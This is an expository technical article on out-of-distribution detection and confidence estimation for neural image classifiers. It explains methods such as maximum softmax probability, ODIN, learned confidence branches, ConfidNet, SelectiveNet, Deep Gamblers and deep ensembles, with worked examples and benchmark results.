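# Training-Time Confidence Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection

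## What it means for a classifier to recognise an unfamiliar input

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples and does well on new pictures that resemble them. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting pictures that differ from those examples, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the picture to a person. Text and speech systems face the same problem, but most of the research uses images.

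*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on images of random noise. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, even though the images contained no digits. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) cited this figure when they argued for training classifiers differently.

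### Why the probabilities mislead

The 91% comes from the last step of the computation. For each class the network computes one number, which can be any size and either sign, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the logits for a picture are 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the softmax probability of cat is 148.4 out of 158.5, or 93.6%. If another picture produces logits of −5, −8 and −9, every class has a far lower score, but the probability of cat is exactly the same. Subtracting ten from every logit shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

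Softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level. The denominator also forces the probabilities to sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The output can show complete doubt only if the logits for all classes are equal, and ordinary training does not push the network to produce equal logits for pictures outside the training set. The exponential makes matters worse, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because it turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If one class's logit is three higher than another's, its probability is about twenty times as large.

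### Near, far, and the threshold rule

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the classifier trained on and belongs to one of the training classes. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD), which in most benchmarks means that it shows a class absent from the training data. The distinction depends on the class, not on picture quality. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which presents their benchmark of detection methods, that a blurry image of a dog is still ID for a classifier of dogs.

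They also divide OOD inputs by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. CIFAR-10, for example, is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects photographed in much the same way, and its far-OOD sets show digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found that resemblance was too ambiguous to judge by meaning, so they sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them.

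Nearly every detector in this literature computes a confidence score s(x) for the input x, accepts the input if s(x) is at least some threshold δ, and rejects it as OOD otherwise. The methods differ in how they obtain the score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). To compute it, we run the picture through the trained network, apply softmax to the logits, and take the largest probability. The cat picture above scores 0.936, so it would be accepted at a threshold of 0.9 but rejected at 0.95. MSP doesn't change the network, and later authors used it as the baseline for their own methods.

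### Two measures, worked by hand

A detector with a low threshold accepts too much, and one with a high threshold rejects too much. Authors therefore report measures that do not depend on one arbitrary choice of δ. Suppose that ten pictures, five of each kind, receive these invented scores:

| Kind | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.85, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five ID scores and five OOD scores form 25 pairs. The top three ID scores are each higher than all five OOD scores, which accounts for 15 pairs. The ID score of 0.85 is higher than four OOD scores, and the ID score of 0.60 is higher than two. The ID score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. A detector that guesses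 gets 50%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID pictures, the threshold has to accept all of them, so δ is 0.60. Three of the five OOD pictures score at least that much, so FPR95 is 60%. This high value is mostly due to the lowest-scoring ID picture. If that picture had scored 0.90, the threshold could have risen to 0.85 and FPR95 would have fallen to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only to 92%.

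MSP can be useful because it can rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, which AUROC measures, even when its individual values are meaningless. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% on the noise images that received an average MSP of 91%. A 91% probability that noise shows a particular digit is absurd, but most real digits scored even higher, so MSP still usually ranked them above the noise.

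Papers differ on which class they count as positive. The definition of FPR95 above comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, who, like Lee and colleagues, count ID inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. The choice does not affect AUROC, since reversing the labels and the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order, but it does change FPR95. If OOD is positive in the example, the detector has to catch all five OOD pictures, so it must reject everything with a score up to 0.95. This also rejects two of the five ID pictures, so FPR95 becomes 40%.

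The labels "near" and "far" need some care, because images that look very different from the training data to a person are not always easier for a network to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MSP does a little better on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD inputs when CIFAR-10 is the training set (AUROC of 90.73% against 88.03%), but worse when CIFAR-100 is the training set (77.76% against 80.27%).

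### Three tasks that share one number

People want a confidence score for at least three purposes, and papers often run them together.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Guo and colleagues found large gaps in modern networks and a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, but the predicted class stays the same because the division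 preserves the order of the logits. On a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

In misclassification detection, a classifier should give lower confidence to its wrong answers on ID inputs than to its right ones. This depends on how confidence ranks the answers, and a perfectly calibrated model can still do this badly. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input has zero calibration error, but its confidence gives no clue as to which answers are wrong. Calibration can also change without affecting the ranking. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulates two models whose confidence values differ by a shift, and they have different calibration errors but identical AUROCs for detecting mistakes.

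In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a classifier should assign lower confidence to inputs from outside the training distribution than to inputs from within it. A classifier that is well calibrated on in-distribution data may still fail to do this. None of the classes is correct for an OOD image, so the true probability that the prediction is correct is zero, but with ten classes the largest softmax probability cannot fall below 10%.

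In real networks too, a method can improve calibration or OOD detection while making misclassification detection worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested popular calibration and OOD methods on misclassification detection and found that most of them made it worse. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards softened targets instead of all-or-nothing labels, improved calibration in their experiments but lowered the AUROC for detecting misclassifications on CIFAR-10 from 90.13% to 81.41%. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, raises near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.03% to 92.33% in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered misclassification AUROC from 84.91% to 79.56%. The two teams used different networks, so these figures are not a controlled comparison, but Zhu and colleagues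 also confirmed in their own runs that LogitNorm detects OOD inputs.

A method that helps detect OOD inputs can make a classifier's mistakes harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues explain why by working out the best possible rejection rule for each task. The rule for catching mistakes is to reject an input when its most probable class is not probable enough. If a rejection counts as one fifth as bad as an error, the cut-off is a true probability of 0.8. The rule for catching OOD inputs is to reject an input when it is too rare among ID data compared with OOD data, regardless of its class probabilities.

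Suppose two classes lie along a line, one centred at −2 and the other at +2. They overlap around 0, so mistakes are concentrated there, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is appropriately low. Almost no examples of either class lie near +10, so an input there probably belongs to neither. But if it had to belong to one of them, it would almost certainly be the class at +2, so MSP is close to 100%. MSP therefore detects unfamiliar inputs that fall between the classes but misses those beyond them. A method that trains the network to separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can detect the ones MSP misses, but it tends to give all ID inputs similarly high confidence, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. A good result on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others.

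### ODIN

Liang and colleagues set out to improve on MSP without retraining anything. Their method, ODIN, keeps the trained network and computes the score in four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network, divide the logits by a temperature T, and note the top softmax probability S.
2. Work out, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise S.
3. Move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction. In symbols, the new picture is x − ε·sign(−∇ log S), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.
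4. Run the altered picture, apply softmax at temperature T again, and compare the top probability with δ.

Temperature cannot change which class wins, but it can change which of two pictures scores higher. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, while an OOD picture produces 6, 3 and 3. At T = 1 the dog scores 0.88 and the OOD picture 0.91, which is the wrong order. At T = 10 the dog scores 0.46 and the OOD picture 0.40. At a low temperature, the one close rival lowers the dog's score. At a high temperature, the score depends mainly on the winning class's average lead over all rivals, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the OOD picture. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. ID pictures tend to have a larger average lead and also more uneven logits among the other classes, presumably because some training classes look alike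 and others do not. They tried temperatures up to 1,000, and improvement levelled off above about 100. At such settings all the scores are close to one over the number of classes, so they can be used for ranking but not for calibration.

The perturbation works because it raises the scores of ID pictures more. To a first approximation, it raises the logarithm of the score by ε times the total size of the gradient, which tends to be larger for ID pictures. An ID picture and an OOD picture that start with the same score therefore tend to end up with different ones. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) adopts this step for a network with a separate confidence output, perturbing each picture to increase that output.

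In an early test, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as OOD inputs. Its developers also designed a harder test, training a network on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and treating the other 20 as OOD. In that test, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset on which they then tested. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) sought to remedy this by choosing ε without OOD data. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. However, when Zhang and colleagues tuned on OOD classes absent from the test, ODIN scored below plain MSP on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 (82.87% AUROC against 88.03%) and above it on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet (89.47% against 85.23%). ODIN's early margins over MSP are best read as what it can achieve when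 someone knows roughly which OOD inputs to expect.

ODIN's pixel step reverses the fast gradient sign method, an attack that nudges a picture away from its correct class until the network misclassifies it. In the context of such attacks, adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed, within a small bound, to make the loss as large as possible. Lee and colleagues use "adversarial" in a different sense. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. They then train the classifier on pictures that their GAN generates at the edge of the training distribution, without any worst-case perturbation.

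### Change the training, or change the score

MSP and ODIN are post-hoc methods, which compute a score from a network that has already been trained. Liang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that unfamiliar inputs are endlessly varied, so training on enough of them would be intractable and might require a much larger network. A post-hoc score works on a network that is already deployed and doesn't change how it classifies the images it accepts.

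Lee and colleagues reply that how well such a score works depends on how the network was trained. If the trained network gives ID and OOD pictures much the same outputs, any formula applied to those outputs can do little to distinguish them. They propose changing the training so that the outputs differ, then applying MSP or ODIN to the retrained network.

That last step shows that the two approaches can be combined, so the dispute is over whether the extra training is worthwhile. Lee and colleagues are surely right that no formula can recover a difference that the network has erased. But how much ordinary training erases is an empirical question, and much of the later work on post-hoc scores in effect assumes that it erases less than MSP suggests. Changing the training also introduces a difficulty that post-hoc scores avoid, because the training set contains pictures and class labels but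 no record of how confident the network should be.

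## Training a second output to report confidence

DeVries and Taylor trained a network to produce a confidence score without using confidence labels. During training, a second output of the network, the confidence branch, sets how much of the correct answer the classifier receives for each example, and providing any of it adds a penalty to the loss. The total loss is lowest if the branch provides the answer only where the classifier would otherwise be wrong. After training, this second output is the confidence score.

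The design is attractive largely because it needs no confidence labels, OOD images or extra passes through the network. Without OOD images to collect, nobody has to guess in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The branch is a small addition to features the network already computes, so one ordinary pass yields both a class and a score, whereas ODIN has to compute a gradient and run the image again. The score also spreads out between 0 and 1, which helps a person decide whether to trust the prediction. Adding the branch has little effect on accuracy. In DeVries and Taylor's experiments, it raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it slightly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

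### Hints in exchange for a penalty

DeVries and Taylor explain the idea with an exam in which a student may ask for hints, each with a small penalty in marks. The student's best strategy is to answer the familiar questions unaided and ask for hints on the rest. The examiner can then tell how sure the student was of each answer by counting the hints used on it.

In the network, the last layer of features feeds two outputs. One is the usual set of class probabilities p. The other is the confidence branch, one or more fully connected layers that end in a single number, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Call this number c. During training, the procedure mixes the network's probabilities with the correct answer:

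p' = c·p + (1 − c)·y

Here y is the correct answer written as probabilities, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. If c is 1, the network gets no help. If c is 0, p' is simply the correct answer. The loss for one example is

L = −log p'_y − λ log c

where p'_y is the mixed probability of the true class and λ sets the price of a hint. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of only 0.1. Without a hint the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. With c at 0.5, the mixed probability rises to 0.55 and the first term falls to 0.60. At λ = 0.1 the hint costs 0.07, so the total is 0.67 and the hint is well worth its price.

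At test time there are no correct answers to mix in, so the system classifies with p alone. It rejects the input as OOD if c is at or below a threshold.

### What the loss rewards

How large a hint is best? A short derivation from the paper's loss answers this for a single example. Hold p_y, the classifier's own probability for the true class, fixed. Since y puts all its weight on the true class, p'_y equals 1 − c(1 − p_y). Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c to zero gives

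(1 − p_y) / [1 − c(1 − p_y)] = λ / c

and solving for c gives

c* = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p_y)], capped at 1.

With λ at 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Classifier's probability for the true class | Best c | Mixed probability after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 (the formula gives 1.82 before the cap) | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | about 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | about 0.10 | 0.91 |

The last column shows that λ sets a threshold of 1/(1 + λ), here 0.91, for the true-class probability. An example above the threshold needs no hint, and the best hint raises any other example's probability exactly to the threshold. The table also shows that c is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. A true-class probability of 0.5 produces a confidence of 0.18, close to the 0.10 for an example that the classifier gets badly wrong.

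The branch computes c from the picture's features, without access to the label. It therefore learns values that suit groups of training pictures with similar features, and a low c means the classifier tends to do badly on pictures like this one.

The best c for a labelled training picture depends on λ and on the classifier's probability for the picture's true class. The loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, and an OOD picture has no true class among the outputs, so using c for OOD detection relies on extrapolation. The branch should give an unfamiliar picture a low score if its features resemble those of hard training pictures. If they resemble those of easy ones, the score will be high, and nothing in the training discourages this.

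Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty: noisy or overlapping classes, a poor fit to the training data, and a mismatch between a test input and the training set. They list the confidence branch among methods that learn from ID data without explicitly considering the mismatch.

In a toy experiment, DeVries and Taylor trained a small network on 500 points in the plane, arranged in an XOR pattern, in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. As they added noise, the branch gave low confidence along the boundaries, where the classes mixed, and high confidence where only one class occurred. A detector of likely mistakes should behave this way, but the result is weak evidence about how the branch behaves in regions with no training points.

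### Making the trade work

The bare loss did not train well, and DeVries and Taylor needed three repairs.

The confidence values tended to drift to 1 for every example, which made them useless. This happens because, as the classifier fits its training data, every true-class probability rises above the threshold for needing a hint. DeVries and Taylor therefore set a fixed budget β for the penalty −log c and let λ vary. After each update, they raise λ if the penalty exceeds β and lower it if the penalty is below β. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 0.91 to 0.99, which brings more examples back under it. They report that OOD detection changes little for budgets between 0.1 and 1.0.

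They set β to 0.3 in their main experiments because the best detection threshold then came out near 0.5. If −log c averages 0.3, the geometric mean of c is 0.74, whether the classifier is accurate or poor. The designer sets the general level of confidence by choosing β, so c is better read as a ranking than as a probability.

Hints also reduce how much the classifier learns from hard examples. By the same derivation, the best hint makes the corrective gradient 90 times weaker for an example with a true-class probability of 0.1, and ten times weaker for one at 0.5. The classifier can then rely on hints where it should learn a more complicated boundary. To counter this, DeVries and Taylor give hints for only half of each batch, so that hard examples still have their full effect half the time.

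The last problem is that the branch learns from the network's mistakes, and a large network can learn to classify every picture in a small training set correctly. DeVries and Taylor saw the branch begin to give low confidence to pictures that should have been easy. The budget probably contributes to this, since it requires some penalty even when the network classifies every example correctly. To keep some training examples difficult, DeVries and Taylor cropped and flipped the pictures and masked random patches of them. So the method needs no confidence labels, but on small datasets its users have to make training harder so that the network keeps making mistakes.

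### The results of 2018

DeVries and Taylor trained DenseNet, WideResNet and VGG13 on SVHN and on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each. Their main set of outliers pooled five collections, made up of a cropped set and a shrunken set from each of Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN, plus iSUN, another scene dataset. They used a single threshold for all five. The table gives the FPR95 in percent. The last two columns are a separate comparison in which both methods perturb the picture before scoring it.

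| Training set | Network | MSP | Confidence branch | ODIN | Branch with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 15.7 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 36.1 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 41.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 11.2 |

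The confidence branch does far better than MSP in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with VGG13, it cuts the share of accepted outliers from 41.6% to 19.2%. The MSP networks were trained with the same data augmentation, so augmentation does not explain the gap.

For the comparison with ODIN, DeVries and Taylor tuned the size of the perturbation for both methods on 1,000 held-out images from each of the outlier datasets in the test. Their claim to need no outliers therefore applies to the comparison with MSP but not to this one. The perturbation hardly matters on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers the branch's FPR95 by between 4.4 and 12.7 points, a substantial part of the total improvement. Even with the perturbation, a DenseNet trained with the branch on CIFAR-10 has an FPR95 of 16.2%, compared with 7.8% for ODIN applied to an ordinary DenseNet.

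A detector also needs a threshold, which can't be tuned on outliers if none are available. DeVries and Taylor suggest tuning it on misclassified ID images from a validation set instead. They choose the threshold that best separates correct classifications from incorrect ones, then apply it to OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 with VGG13, the branch's detection error (the probability of a mistake when ID and OOD inputs are equally common) is 9.1% with a threshold tuned on real outliers and 10.8% with the substitute. The substitute threshold was higher than the ideal one in every test, so it rejects more ID images but lets through fewer outliers.

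This is the paper's best support for the extrapolation, because it indicates that the branch scores unfamiliar and misclassified pictures in roughly the same range. But MSP loses less from the switch to the substitute threshold. The branch's lead over MSP shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.5 on VGG13, and on DenseNet a lead of 0.7 points becomes a deficit of 0.9. The method was meant for situations with no outliers available, and there its advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

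The confidence branch did poorly in an early test on data other than images. In *Image-based OoD-Detector Principles on Graph-based Input Data in Human Action Recognition*, Bayer, Münch and Arens (2020) used moving skeletons, in which each frame is a graph of a person's joints. They left out one of 32 actions at a time and treated it as OOD. MSP and ODIN gave reasonable results, but the methods that altered the network, including the confidence branch, did worse within this dataset and also reduced classification accuracy.

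### Regressing the probability of the true class

Because this trade-off is delicate, an alternative is to give the second output an explicit target. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) do this in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* to catch mistakes on ID inputs. They object that MSP uses the probability of the predicted class, which is high whether or not the prediction is right, and they prefer the probability of the true class. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. MSP is 0.6 whichever animal the picture shows, but the true-class probability is 0.6 if it shows a cat and 0.4 if it shows a dog.

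If this quantity is above 1/2, the prediction must be correct, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because some other class must have a probability above 1/K. With ten classes, right and wrong predictions can therefore overlap only between 0.1 and 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice, and suggest this is because overconfident networks rarely produce middling probabilities.

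The true class is unknown at test time, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the true-class probability from the image. They first train the classifier and freeze it. They then attach five dense layers to its last feature layer and train these to match the true-class probability on the training set, using squared error as the loss. Finally, they copy the classifier's feature layers and fine-tune the copy for the confidence task. The original classifier stays frozen, so its predictions do not change. ConfidNet is therefore close to a post-hoc method, although it requires another round of training.

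Both designs tie confidence to the true-class probability. By the derivation above, DeVries and Taylor's best c rises with that probability until c reaches 1. ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability directly, on a scale that does not depend on a budget. Its training cannot disturb the classifier, but this also rules out any improvement to the features that joint training might bring.

Corbière and colleagues mainly report AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve with mistakes as the positive class. It is high if the least confident predictions include most of the mistakes and few correct answers. ConfidNet beat MSP on this measure in every setting they tried:

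| Dataset and network | MSP | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 | 57.37 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.18 | 50.72 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.36 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 71.99 | 73.68 |

The gain is large on the simplest network and modest elsewhere. ConfidNet raises AUROC from 91.53% to 92.12% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.67% to 86.28% on CIFAR-100. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many passes through the network with random units switched off, reaches 92.08% on CIFAR-10 without a second network, but needs much more computation per image.

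ConfidNet, like the confidence branch, has too few mistakes to learn from. On CIFAR-100 the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training pictures but only 65.96% of validation pictures, so its training results understate how often it is wrong on new pictures. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data instead. This made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST it lowered AUPR-Error from 57.34% to 33.41%, because an accurate classifier makes very few mistakes on a small held-out set.

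The scarcity of errors also helps explain why ConfidNet is trained on a graded target. A correct prediction with a true-class probability of 0.6 was closer to being wrong than one with 0.99, so even correct predictions carry some information about difficulty. Training the second network to predict only "right" or "wrong" lowered AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 from 49.94% to 47.95%. The journal version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), adds that a deeper ConfidNet performs no better, which suggests that the training signal limits performance, not the size of the second network.

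### Building abstention into the loss

ConfidNet and the confidence branch produce a confidence score but leave the decision to reject an input until after training. Two methods from 2019 make that decision part of training. Both are designed for selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer. The system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those inputs.

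Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, ask the user to fix a target coverage before training. The network has a prediction output and a selection output g, which lies between 0 and 1. The selective loss is

(Σ g_i ℓ_i) / (Σ g_i) + 32 · max(0, target − average g)²

where ℓ_i is the ordinary loss on example i. The first term is the average loss over the examples that the network chooses to answer, and the second is a penalty for answering too few. Take four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. Answering all of them gives an average of 0.6. Dropping the last one reduces the average to 0.13 and the coverage to 75%. With a target of 70% there is no penalty, so dropping it pays. With a target of 90% the penalty is 0.72, and the network is better off answering all four.

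Geifman and El-Yaniv also use an exam story, in which students must answer questions on any five of ten possible topics. Alice studies only the five easiest, while Bob's mother makes him study all ten, and we are meant to expect Alice to do better. Unlike the student in DeVries and Taylor's story, who tries every question and accepts a penalty for help, Alice doesn't study the topics she plans to skip.

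Applying this policy strictly is dangerous early in training, before the network has learned which examples are easy. SelectiveNet therefore has a third output, which performs the same prediction task as the first but must answer every example. It contributes half of the total loss and is unused after training. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without it, the network would fit only a fraction of the training set before it had built useful features, and would overfit to the wrong examples.

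On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.86% of the images it answered, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network thresholded on MSP. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, a difference of about seven images in 7,000. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is consistent but small in absolute terms, because MSP already removes most of the errors. On SVHN at 95% coverage, the two methods had the same error rate.

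Geifman and El-Yaniv also took networks trained for one coverage and moved the threshold to obtain another. The network trained for 90% coverage had an error of 0.79% at 80% coverage, slightly below the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. It was clearly worse only at 70% coverage, with an error of 0.51% against 0.32% for the network trained for 70%. Specialised training like Alice's seems to matter less than it does in the exam story, at least for moderate changes of coverage.

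Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid the need to fix a coverage. They add one more class to the softmax, which stands for abstaining, and treat classification as a horse race. The network splits its stake between the horses and its own pocket. A stake on the winner pays out o times over, and money kept back returns unchanged. The loss is

−log(o·p_y + p_abstain)

where p_y is the stake on the true class. For a task with m classes, the payoff o has to lie between 1 and m. Below 1 it is never worth betting, and above m it is never worth holding back.

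Under this loss, the network should bet only if the most probable class has a chance above 1/o of being correct, so a higher payoff o makes it less cautious. With ten classes and a payoff of 2, the best abstention output is twice the probability that the most probable class is wrong, up to a maximum of 1. If that class has a 90% chance of being correct, the network should keep back 0.2 of its stake. At 60% it should keep back 0.8, and at 50% or less it should not bet.

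Abstention in Deep Gamblers works much like a hint in DeVries and Taylor's method, since it earns partial credit on an example that the network cannot answer. DeVries and Taylor penalize hints with a separate loss term. Deep Gamblers has no such term, because any probability given to abstention is no longer available for the classes.

With this loss, too, a network can gain by abstaining instead of learning to classify. On CIFAR-10, networks learned to abstain on every input when the payoff was below 6.3. Liu and colleagues solved this by training with the ordinary loss for the first 100 epochs, then switching to the gambler's loss. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also notes that the payoff stays fixed throughout training, so nothing explicitly directs abstention towards the harder examples.

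On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, Liu and colleagues report an error of 0.66%, against 0.86% for SelectiveNet. Their network also had a lower error at full coverage (6.12% against 6.79%), so part of the gain comes from better classification rather than better decisions about when to abstain. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet had the lower error, 0.32% against 0.43%.

Liu and colleagues' paper is the more interesting of the two for OOD detection because it includes a small OOD test. They trained a network on two overlapping clusters of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a third cluster at (5, −5) only at test time. The abstention output rejected the new cluster about as readily as points on the boundary. A score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, rejected the new cluster only after rejecting most of the other points.

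This result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because the location makes the test easier. The point (5, −5) is equally far from both training clusters, so it lies on the continuation of the boundary between them, where a network trained to abstain on boundary points may abstain too. A cluster at (5, 5), far out on one class's side, would be a better test of whether the network can detect inputs unlike its training data.

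### Where these methods are in use

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses these designs to predict errors. *PPGF* (2025) uses ConfidNet in a time-series forecasting system to estimate how far to trust a pattern classifier. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026) applies the same scheme to music, with a frozen classifier and a trained head, but modifies the target so that a margin controls it. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) follows SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers with another loss for selective prediction.

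*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) adapts the confidence branch, citing DeVries and Taylor as its inspiration. It trains a confidence output alongside the prediction of a turbine's emissions, but without hints. Because emissions predictions can be wrong by different amounts, the size of the error supplies a target for the confidence output. The target is close to 1 when the error is small relative to a set tolerance, and falls as the error grows. Where such a measure exists, there is little reason to accept the complications of training with hints.

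In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained networks with the losses of DeVries and Taylor, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers. The learned confidence outputs were among the best scores for detecting ID mistakes, but other scores were best on OOD inputs. One would expect this pattern from losses that depend only on training data. Even the advantage on ID mistakes is disputed. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a large 2023 comparison in which plain MSP remained the best score.

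A confidence output can also look more informative than it is. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs and reports its own confidence. Across a whole benchmark, confidence tracks failure, and VGGT fails on 64% of the image pairs in the least confident quarter. But within each quarter, where pairs have similar confidence, differences in confidence barely predict failure better than chance. A separate probe trained to predict failure still does better than chance there. The confidence output evidently reflects which kinds of scene are hard but leaves out much of what determines whether a particular reconstruction fails.

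## Training an ensemble in which each member misses some classes

The confidence outputs described so far learn only from pictures of known classes. Removing some classes from the classifier's list and treating their pictures as OOD supplies unfamiliar pictures without collecting new ones, but the classifier then can't recognise the removed classes. Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, therefore trained several classifiers, each missing a different group of classes, and combined their outputs. This leave-out ensemble differs from an ordinary ensemble, in which every member learns every class.

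### Ordinary ensembles and disagreement

If we train the same network five times from different random starting weights, we get five slightly different classifiers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses this to measure uncertainty. Each member of the deep ensemble trains on the whole training set, with its own starting weights and random order of examples. The ensemble then averages its members' probabilities.

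Disagreement between members can be a sign that a picture is unfamiliar. All five must fit the training pictures, so they tend to agree on similar ones. On other pictures, their answers depend more on their random starting weights. Suppose one member gives an OOD picture 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, while another gives it 0.1 for cat and 0.9 for dog. Each member's MSP is 0.9, but their average is 0.5 for both classes, so the MSP of the average is 0.5.

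Entropy can be used to distinguish this case from one in which both members are unsure. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. The averaged prediction above has an entropy of 0.693. The two members have an average entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368, called the mutual information, comes from their disagreement. If both members had given 0.5 to each class, the entropy of the average would still be 0.693, but the mutual information would be zero.

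Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST digits and tested them on pictures of letters. As they added members, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose on the letters and stayed low on the digits. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An unfamiliar input can evidently go undetected if it resembles a known class and every member assigns it to that class.

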